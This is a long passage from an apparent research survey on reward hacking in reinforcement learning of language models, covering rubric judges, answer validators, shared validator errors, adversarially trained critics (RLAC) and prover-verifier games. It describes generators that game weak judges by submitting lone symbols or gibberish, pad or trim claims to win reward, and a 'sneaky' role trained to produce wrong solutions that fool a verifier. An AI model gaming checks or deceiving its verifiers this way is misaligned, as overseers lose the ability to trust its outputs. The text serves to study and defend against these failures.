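A judge that checks separate requirements has less room to rely on a vague overall impression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tested this approach on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decided whether the answer met each one. One generator was trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria. Another was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92%.

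Every 25 updates, the researchers measured how many of the criteria that the generator had newly satisfied, according to its judge, were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and later lost a quarter of its gain. The generator trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

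Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or treated a related topic as a match. A judge that checks criteria one at a time can therefore still be systematically lenient.

Using a strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained generator, while equally strong judges without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and less concise. A generator that adds claims to cover a list of required points can get more of them wrong without losing reward.

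### Validators that know the answer

Simple programs are rigid when they check mathematics against known answers, although this kind of checking seems safer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based checks rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer was in an unexpected format. They therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected.

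An off-the-shelf 1.5B model in this role raised the generator's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the same model for the task improved its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 iterations of training the generator, the reward from the fine-tuned model jumped, while an independent check by GPT-4o found no such improvement and later found a steep decline. The generator had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the score with rules alone.

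In a separate test, the off-the-shelf model accepted gibberish 21% of the time, twice as often as the fine-tuned version, and lone symbols 24% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find these flaws. If they are right, a validator that holds up in one training run can still fail in another with a stronger generator.

A different 3B model, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the trick answers. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. Wang's judges failed even though they also answered without written reasoning, but they had no reference answer, so they had to work out for themselves whether a solution was right.

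### Why shared errors are easier to learn

The brace trick worked because the same output could succeed on one problem after another. Random errors can't be exploited this way. Suppose a validator gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the answer. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8, and any wrong answer earns 0.2. In the notation used for raters, d − f = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so accuracy is rewarded less than it should be, but no wrong answer earns more than another. If the validator instead always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind earns as much as a correct answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which random noise of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one point, and other work in which systematic errors slowed, stalled or wrecked training.

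Their own experiment separates the number of validator errors from how widely those errors are shared across problems. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a validator that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each. In one version every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in the other all 64 had the same one. The validator's false-positive rate was the same in both.

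Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and accuracy after training was 97.4%. When all problems shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16%, and accuracy was 84.0%.

The update rule explains the difference. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so making an answer likelier on one problem tends to make it likelier on others. Let u be the share of problems on which the validator accepts a certain wrong answer, and let V be the baseline, here the average reward. The update then pushes the answer up with weight 1 − V where the validator accepts it, and down with weight V where the validator rejects it. If the model is equally likely to give the answer on every problem, and the problems influence one another equally, the average push is

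u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V = 0.5, a wrong answer that is accepted on one problem in 64 gets a push of about −0.48, and one that is accepted on every problem gets +0.5. As training raises V, fewer wrong answers are accepted often enough to get a positive push. Real models give an answer more often on some problems than on others, so in the full analysis the push depends on how much of the model's tendency to give the answer falls on problems where it is accepted. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect of sharing one model across problems disappeared.

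The effect of repairing a validator depends on which errors are removed, so an audit that only counts errors can miss large differences between repairs. In one test, the researchers removed either a wrong answer that the validator accepted on every problem or an equal number of scattered errors. The first repair led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%, and the difference grew to 38 points with a larger learning rate.

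The experiment used a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on a task with two-digit answers, and the researchers planted the errors in the model beforehand. The ten runs with a fully shared error varied widely, ending with between 2% and 56% of rewarded answers wrong, so the average of 16% isn't clearly above the starting level. The increase was clear with a larger learning rate and with other training algorithms. It is still a hypothesis that the same rule governs large models, where a shared error is more likely to be a style of argument than an identical string.

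### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubrics and a range of judges, and had three frontier models grade the results. Generators trained with an inexpensive open model, Gemma 4 26B, came within 1 point of the best result on average, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models. An even cheaper selection saved 99.7% and fell 2.7 points short, although the gap was 6.2 points in one setting.

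Much of the conflict with the other studies disappears because the cheap judge here, Gemma 4 26B, is fairly capable. It costs less mainly because its price per word is low. Training with a much weaker judge, LFM2 24B, left the smallest generator well below its untrained score. Even the generator trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge was, at its peak, only about 2 points behind the strong judge's generator on HealthBench. The serious damage came from continuing to train after the peak.

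The studies also measure success differently. Plesner and colleagues used frontier models to grade the answers with rubrics, so their grading could not detect the kind of harm that Mahmoud and colleagues' judges detected only without a rubric. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models may also share errors with the training judges. Wang instead compared answers with known solutions.

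One of the failures fits the idea that the type of error a judge makes matters more than the number. Training collapsed when the original Qwen3 8B judged a generator that had started out as the same model, even though this judge agreed with the frontier models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did (both had an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge may have made the same mistakes as the generator, but Plesner and colleagues did not test for that. They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the generators trained with it turned out, which a developer starting a new project cannot do.

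### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting, from the training data alone, that a judge has begun to fail. A judge could give the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The generator would then receive the same rewards, make the same updates and write the same answers in both worlds, so the complete training record, including every probability and gradient, would be identical. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

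Some warning signs can still work in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much the probability it assigned to them fell when the rubric was removed. In all four of their main runs, this gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in those scores. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about guarantees that hold whatever the truth is. The signal presumably depends on the generator understanding the rubric better than its judge applies it, which may not be true elsewhere.

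Training with a fixed validator can be corrected reliably only with outside information about which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, which reveal the true label of some accepted answers, and use it to steer the model's updates away from errors. In their language model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell under the fixed validator alone, and adding audits reversed the decline in correctness.

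## A critic whose objections are checked by an outside validator

An audit of randomly sampled answers spends much of its effort checking claims that are true. *RLAC* (Wu et al., ICLR 2026) brings outside information into every round of training and uses a critic to choose which claims to check.

### From every check to the worst one

Let C(s) be the set of requirements that an answer to instruction s should meet, for example that each date in a biography is right. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement, so the generator should maximise the average value of

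∏ R(s, a, c), taken over all c in C(s)

A product of zeros and ones always equals the smallest of them, so the same goal is

max over π_g of E[ min over c of R(s, a, c) ]

where π_g is the generator and E is the average over instructions and answers. Finding the minimum requires only one failed requirement, if there is one. This matters most for computer programs, where C(s) includes every possible input and nobody could list it. The search is the job of a critic π_c, which reads the instruction and the answer and proposes a requirement c:

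max over π_g, min over π_c of E[ R(s, a, c) ], with c drawn from π_c(· | s, a)

The last two expressions are equal because the critic receives the answer before choosing a requirement. An ideal critic can pick the worst requirement separately for each answer, so its overall average is the average of the individual minimums.

The equivalence therefore assumes that the critic finds a real failure in every answer that has one, that it proposes only genuine requirements, and that the validator is always right. A critic that misses failures can only make the generator's reward too high. In the notation used earlier for raters, the reward is 1 − e·d, while the share of fully correct answers is 1 − e. If 90% of answers contain an error and the critic exposes 60% of those, the generator's average reward is 0.46, although only 10% of its answers are correct. In practice the two models also take turns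 making small updates, so the generator trains against the current critic rather than an ideal one.

The objective does not reward completeness. A biography with no claims passes automatically, since a product with no terms equals 1. The critic cannot object to an omission because it is instructed to identify a false claim.

### One round of training

The generator and the critic start as copies of the same language model. Neither has access to the material the validator uses, so the critic has to find errors using only what the model has already learned.

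1. The generator writes K answers to each instruction (ten for biographies, eight for programs).
2. The critic proposes N possible failures for each answer (four for biographies, two for programs).
3. The validator checks each proposal and returns 0 or 1.
4. For each instruction, the algorithm pairs answers that survived with answers that did not, and updates the generator on these pairs.
5. For each answer, it pairs objections that the validator upheld with objections that it rejected, and updates the critic.
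6. The reference models for both updates move forward to the next round.

Both updates use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. For a surviving answer a⁺ and a refuted answer a⁻, the generator's loss is

−log σ( β · log[π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − β · log[π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. At the start of a round the generator equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of a⁺ and halving that of a⁻ lowers the loss to 0.22. The critic's loss has the same form, with objections in place of answers.

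If all ten biographies of one person survive, or none does, there are no pairs to learn from. This is why the generator writes so many answers, and why more objections are not always better. The published pseudocode tests each answer against a single objection, but in an appendix an answer survives only if it withstands all N. If each objection independently succeeded 40% of the time, one objection would refute 40% of answers and four would refute 87%.

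Wu and colleagues give an example of what the critic learns. A biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud included the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

### The biography experiment

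The main experiment used 170 people with Wikipedia biographies, 120 for training and 50 for testing. The generators were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which were instructed to write exactly four or eight sentences. The validator first confirmed that a disputed claim came from the biography, then checked it against Wikipedia using the fact-checking component of *FActScore*. The final measure, also from *FActScore*, was precision, the share of claims that are correct.

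The main alternative is FactTune-FS (Tian et al., 2024), which checks every claim in every biography and then uses DPO to favour the biographies with higher precision. Longer biographies need more checks, since one of eight sentences has about 30 claims and one of four sentences about 17. Splitting a text into claims also produces near-duplicates, so a single statement can count several times in the score. In an example from *RLAC*, one sentence about the Hong Kong singer and actor Aaron Kwok yields seven "facts", including that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer.

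The results for the larger model with eight sentences were as follows. ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that rates the whole text.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

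RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS, mostly because it made four checks per biography instead of about 30. With four-sentence biographies, the factor was 4.4. Precision fell at first, from 0.653 to 0.641, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the untrained critic, whose objections were often trivial or wrong.

The advantage in precision is less certain than the saving. For the smaller model, the researchers repeated the eight-sentence experiment with three random seeds. RLAC averaged 0.831 (standard deviation 0.016) and FactTune-FS averaged 0.793 (standard deviation 0.017). The two methods produced about the same number of correct claims (21.5 and 21.7), but RLAC produced 1.3 fewer incorrect ones, so the improvement looks real for the smaller model. The published seed study does not cover the larger model. If its results vary as much, a gap of 0.022 is about what one would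 expect between two runs of the same method. With the larger model, FactTune-FS's biographies also contained, on average, about 0.8 more correct claims and 0.8 more incorrect ones than RLAC's.

Both methods are still far from the goal in the derivation. At an average of 3.03 incorrect claims per biography, only about one biography in 20 would have none if errors occurred independently.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 170 medical conditions. RLAC raised the smaller model's precision from 0.909 to 0.955, while FactTune-FS reached 0.945 with 6.8 times as many checks.

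### Precision gained by saying less

To test whether the critic must keep learning, the researchers trained another generator against a frozen copy of the initial critic, with the same validator. In a separate run, they kept the critic but replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The figures match the smaller model's eight-sentence setting.

| Version | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | All claims | Precision |
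|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 19.62 | 12.08 | 31.70 | 0.619 |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 21.54 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 26.42 | 0.817 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 32.67 | 0.607 |

The fixed critic gives slightly higher precision, 0.825 (17.77 / 21.54) versus 0.817 (21.58 / 26.42). But the generator trained against it reached that score with a third fewer claims than it had started with. It was still supposed to write eight sentences, so it went from about four claims per sentence to fewer than three, and the length requirement did not keep the amount of information constant.

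Compared with the untrained model, the generator made 8.3 fewer incorrect claims and only 1.9 fewer correct ones. Dropping claims at random would have left precision at 0.619, so the generator had learned something about which of its claims were risky, and this could benefit a reader. The generator trained with the co-trained critic made 5.3 fewer claims in total than the untrained model, but two more correct ones. Omission alone cannot add correct claims, so this generator must also have fixed errors or found other true things to say.

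On their project page, Wu and colleagues describe the fixed critic's result as "over-precision rather than genuine improvement". Whether that is fair depends on how much harm a false claim does relative to the good a true one does. If that ratio is below about 3.6, the co-trained critic gives the better biography, since it comes with 3.81 more correct claims and 1.07 more incorrect ones. Using the co-trained critic's averages from the three seeds raises the break-even ratio to about 6. The training objective favors the fixed critic, whose generator makes fewer errors. The argument for the co-trained critic is that its biographies are more informative, which the objective does not measure.

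There is also no good evidence that the fixed critic improves precision. The 0.008 difference in precision is half the standard deviation between runs. The difference of 3.8 correct claims is about 12 times the standard deviation for the co-trained version, but the fixed critic's variation is unknown.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five other training methods on a common benchmark and found a more extreme case. FAITH, the method with the highest precision on biographies, produced only 0.6 claims per answer on average, of which 0.4 had support. Its developers had trained it on short questions, where a brief answer earns full credit. A precision score should therefore always be reported with the number of correct claims.

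During training, the share of disputed claims that the validator judged correct quickly rose to about 0.81 with the fixed critic. With the co-trained critic, it rose more slowly, to about 0.6. (The text of *RLAC* places the 0.6 figure at round 16, although the plotted curves stop at 12.) Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned to evade the fixed critic. The rise alone does not prove this, because a critic also fails more often when fewer errors remain.

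Comparing each critic with random guessing makes their reading more plausible. By the end, 17.5% of the claims in the fixed critic's biographies were incorrect, so picking claims at random would have been right that often. The fixed critic was right about 19% of the time. The co-trained critic was right about 40% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing. These comparisons are rough because they mix verdicts from training with claim counts from the test, but the fixed critic seems to have lost nearly all of its ability to locate the errors that remained.

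One likely reason is that a fixed critic keeps disputing the same kinds of claim. If it usually disputes dates, the generator can avoid its objections by leaving dates out, whereas a critic that keeps learning would start disputing other kinds of claim. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not break down the missing claims by type.

With random verdicts, the generator fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.607. The drop is small enough to be noise, but there was clearly no improvement. The approval formula predicts this, since random verdicts make d equal to f. As a control, the run rules out the possibility that the generator improves simply by training on its own biographies. We can infer little from it about a validator's consistent mistakes, which Li and colleagues found more damaging than scattered ones.

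### The code experiment

For programs, the critic proposes an input on which the code might fail. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference solution on that input and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, or if the generator's program crashes, the critic wins. The generator cannot avoid refutation by leaving things out, as it can with a biography, because missing output will not match the reference output.

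RLAC used 2,000 training problems, 9% of the set used to train two rival methods. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on several public benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran the data set's own tests reached 55.9, and one that used a fixed reward model reached 55.3. RLAC also ran 97.5% fewer tests, but this matters less than in the biography experiment because running a test takes very little computation.

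In one example, the generator's code for resizing a drawing canvas returned a blank canvas of the new size and lost the existing picture. Before training, the critic proposed testing the code on an empty canvas, which could not reveal the problem. After training, it proposed a small canvas with every pixel filled in, so the test could show that the picture was lost.

With a fixed critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With a co-trained critic, it stayed above 39%. As with biographies, better code could also lower this share, but the generator's score on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, rose only from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one. Wu and colleagues report that the fixed critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and that the generator avoided them by simplifying its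 output instead of fixing bugs.

The final HumanEval scores, 93.3% with the adversarial critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, differ by only two of the benchmark's 164 problems. Another result in *RLAC* suggests that a change in the reference solutions can easily produce such a gap. In the main experiment, these solutions came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was also the generator's starting model. When the researchers used GPT-4o's solutions instead and trained with the adversarial critic again, the HumanEval score was 92.1%, the same as with the fixed critic. The average over all benchmarks hardly changed (56.5), so the overall gain does not depend on which model wrote the reference solutions. But the HumanEval scores are too close to show that a co-trained critic leads to better programs. The decline in detection is stronger evidence against the fixed critic.

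### What the validator counts as true

In the biography experiment, the same fact-checking tool supplied both the training reward and the test score, so a generator that learned to exploit a weakness in the tool would do well on both. Testing on held-out people rules out memorised answers but not this kind of exploitation. The code experiment is stronger here because the benchmarks have their own tests, which the generator never trained against.

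Wikipedia also omits many true facts. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article, it supported only about two fifths of the claims that web searches had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. Under such a validator, a critic can win by attacking a true claim that the article doesn't mention. The probability f that an objection to a true claim succeeds is then well above zero, and the generator learns to avoid obscure true statements. This bias moves the reward away from truth, even though it doesn't come from raters' preferences.

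Errors of this kind tend to be one-sided. Two members of the same team labelled 300 claims by hand and compared their verdicts with those of an automated checker that used web searches. Where both people agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If Wikipedia checks behave similarly, a claim that survives is very probably true, but a refuted claim may well be true too. The precision scores in the biography experiment would then be too low for every method, though not necessarily by the same amount.

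The reference solutions for programs may contain bugs. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the data set's original tests, but some of those tests were faulty or incomplete. If the reference and the generator's program share a bug, their outputs match and the validator rejects a sound objection. This is more likely when the same model wrote both.

There is still little independent evidence. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published gains of any of the five methods they studied, and on their common benchmark none of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. They did not test RLAC or FactTune-FS, and they trained each method only once, on smaller budgets than the original papers. Their result is a reason to be cautious about factuality gains measured on a single benchmark. The test set for RLAC's main result had only 50 people.

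*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* rebuilt RLAC for tasks that had no outside validator, such as recognising humour or intent in conversations and video clips. A frozen copy of the starting model judged the critic's objections instead. Scores changed by +1.5, +2.3, −1.2 and +10.6 points on four benchmarks, and overall this version did about as well as two methods that reward answers for meeting written criteria. It served as a baseline for the paper's own method, which did better on all four benchmarks. It also used a different update algorithm from the original RLAC and trained the critic on fewer examples, so its modest results cannot be attributed to the missing validator alone.

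In *RLAC*, a single critic chooses which claims the validator checks, and that critic starts with the same knowledge and misconceptions as the generator. If both models have learned the same wrong birthplace for someone, nothing prompts the critic to challenge it, and the critic can learn from the validator only if it happens to raise the claim anyway. Wu and colleagues did not try a critic built from a different model, which might have caught some of the incorrect claims that remained in the smaller model's biographies, an average of 4.8 in each.

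## Prover-verifier games and training against a deliberate deceiver

The critic in *RLAC* looks for errors that the generator made by accident. In a prover-verifier game, the generator (the prover) also makes errors on purpose. Part of its training rewards it for wrong answers that a judge (the verifier) accepts, and the verifier then trains on those answers.

### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts interactive proofs from complexity theory, in which a weak but trusted verifier exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover. In the paper's game, the verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover always argues for "yes", so the two cooperate when "yes" is true and compete when it is false. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and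 sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. The game works as intended when the verifier commits first, before seeing the particular question, and the prover then responds as well as it can. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this version, called Stackelberg equilibria, are exactly those in which the verifier is complete and sound.

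In one experiment, the verifier had to determine whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The researchers then froze the verifier and continued training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false case. When the researchers optimised the prover's message directly, it rejected about 99% of them. Another verifier, trained with a prover that only ever helped it, accepted all the false cases.

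The proof covers only a narrow class of games. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that it depends on restrictions such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same input. Without these restrictions, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They propose letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini, trained this way to check programs with GPT-4o as the prover, was about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may come from a weak baseline, since the lone verifier also became much more accurate when they replaced some of its guesses with the true labels during training.

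### One generator with two roles

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models solving school mathematics problems. The generator plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. It earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

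Let x be a problem and z a solution. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Write h(x) for the solution from the helpful role and s(x) for the one from the sneaky role. The two properties then become

completeness: c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x

soundness: if c(x, g(x)) = 0, then v(x, g(x)) = 0, for every x and every generator g of the same kind

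In words, the helpful role always produces a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and no comparable generator can get a wrong solution accepted. The verifier's loss gives equal weight to the two roles:

L = ½ · E[ ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ · E[ ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]

Here ℓ is zero when the score equals the label and positive otherwise. The generator's reward is r(v, q), where q is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 if it does not. It has to meet two conditions:

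r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits the generator's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly at the equilibria where the verifier commits first, provided the generator can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. The proof also requires an available verifier that can classify every solution correctly, which a small language model cannot be expected to do.

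In practice, the verifier learns from pairs made up of a correct solution z⁺ and a wrong one z⁻. Its score V can now be any number, and its loss is

−log σ( V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻) ) + λ · V(x, z)²

where the last term keeps scores close to zero. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, which would train the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.) The first term is the same formula that developers use to train reward models on human preferences. The difference is that the known answer, and not a rater, determines which solution counts as better.

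The practical reward also departs from the theory. The generator writes several solutions to a problem in one role, and the algorithm shifts the verifier's scores for them so that the average is 0. If a solution's score is above average, its reward is that score if it fits the role and the negative of that score if it does not. All other solutions get −1. Suppose four solutions from the helpful role have shifted scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and only the second is wrong. Their rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. This violates the first condition, because the wrong solution gets a higher reward than the two correct ones that the verifier scored below average.

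Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the verifier's score to solutions that fit the role and −2 to the rest, but training went worse. The two roles quickly developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell which role had written a solution. A verifier can then do well by recognising the role without checking the mathematics. With the reward they preferred, the classifier was nearly perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance in the last.

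### What happened from round to round

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the generator's. The problems came from GSM8K, which Wang later used, plus 100,000 similar ones generated with ChatGPT. In each round, the verifier first trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the initial generator and the generators of earlier rounds. It then stayed fixed while the generator trained against it. Both models started each round from their original parameters, so only the verifier's training data carried over.

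In the first round, the verifier had seen only the generator's natural mistakes, and the generator in its sneaky role easily found wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Some early solutions barely addressed the problem. In one, the generator speculated about a lemonade seller's plans and relatives instead of calculating how many glasses the seller had left.

The flaws became subtler in later rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two sneaky solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. The round 1 solution calculated 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, the arithmetic was correct but based on a misreading of the problem, with Shawna's age calculated as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4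 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds but the lowest stayed very low, so the solutions had fewer bad parts but still contained a flaw GPT-4 could detect.

The verifier also became harder to fool. With each round, the sneaky role needed more updates before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Because the two roles shared parameters, the researchers checked this by training separate attackers against the verifiers from each round, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the generator's computation, no attack on verifiers from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 updates. At a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might still succeed.

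Training failed at both extremes of verifier size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the generator's computation made training unstable, and the generator wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions, and that a generator can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself, although badly chosen training settings could also be responsible. Between these extremes, the verifier improved despite a large gap in ability, as long as retraining continued.

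The generator's accuracy in the helpful role rose over the rounds but dipped towards the end of each one. The same parameters were also learning to produce wrong answers, which may explain the dips.

Some of the verifier's progress did not require a deceiver. In a comparison run, the generator had no assigned role and trained only to raise the verifier's score, until the generator's accuracy collapsed. The verifier then retrained on the results. Over several rounds, the verifier generally took longer to exploit, with the clearest gains at medium model sizes, but its resistance to deliberately sneaky attackers improved only some of the time.

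### Human checkers with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small verifier could check would also be easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected nearly 16,000 verdicts. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful role's solutions with each round. By the end they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, even though the generator was considerably better at mathematics.

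Training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from heavily optimised models as when judging those from less optimised ones. The generator had learned to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, even when its answers were right.

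In each round, the study left out about a third of the problems because the generator's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. The improvement therefore applies to problems that the generator solves only some of the time, and that set can change between rounds.

The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky role's solutions. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. The wrong solutions in the main study came from the helpful role. The study is therefore good evidence that people catch more of that role's mistakes after this training, but it did not test whether they can resist a generator trained to deceive.

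### The legibility tax

The helpful generator was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. OpenAI estimates that the game achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful generator and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

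The comparison may overstate the tax. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but still readable, although they knew of no principled way to choose when. In the game, the generator also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it to the reader, and working out an answer can involve detours that a proof should leave out.

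A newer comparison suggests that the tension between accuracy and legibility is common but not inevitable. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took the reasoning behind correct answers from 12 open models, gave small models growing portions of it, and measured how often the small models could then reach the answer. The more accurate of the 12 tended to write less useful reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate and ranked first for usefulness.

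When small models checked mathematics, they also raised fewer false alarms on the more useful reasoning. For graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because small models lack the facts needed to check those answers. They also scored correct solutions with three existing reward models and found almost no relation between the scores and usefulness. Ordinary reward models therefore barely reward a generator for writing solutions that a weaker model can follow.

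### A separate translator

Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working as a proof. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue for a different one.

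This changes the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful generator to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when its answer is correct. A system can then be checkable even though it sometimes gets the answer wrong. Their theorem states that, when the verifier commits first, the models are at an equilibrium exactly if

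- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer,
- the verifier accepts every faithful translation that has the correct answer, and
- the verifier rejects every solution that has a wrong answer.

The theorem assumes the same two conditions on the reward, a translator that can produce any solution, and a perfect verifier. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes.

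Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the base model for the solver and the translator, and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They trained them over eight rounds of the game on 16,000 problems from an extended version of GSM8K, and tested them on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

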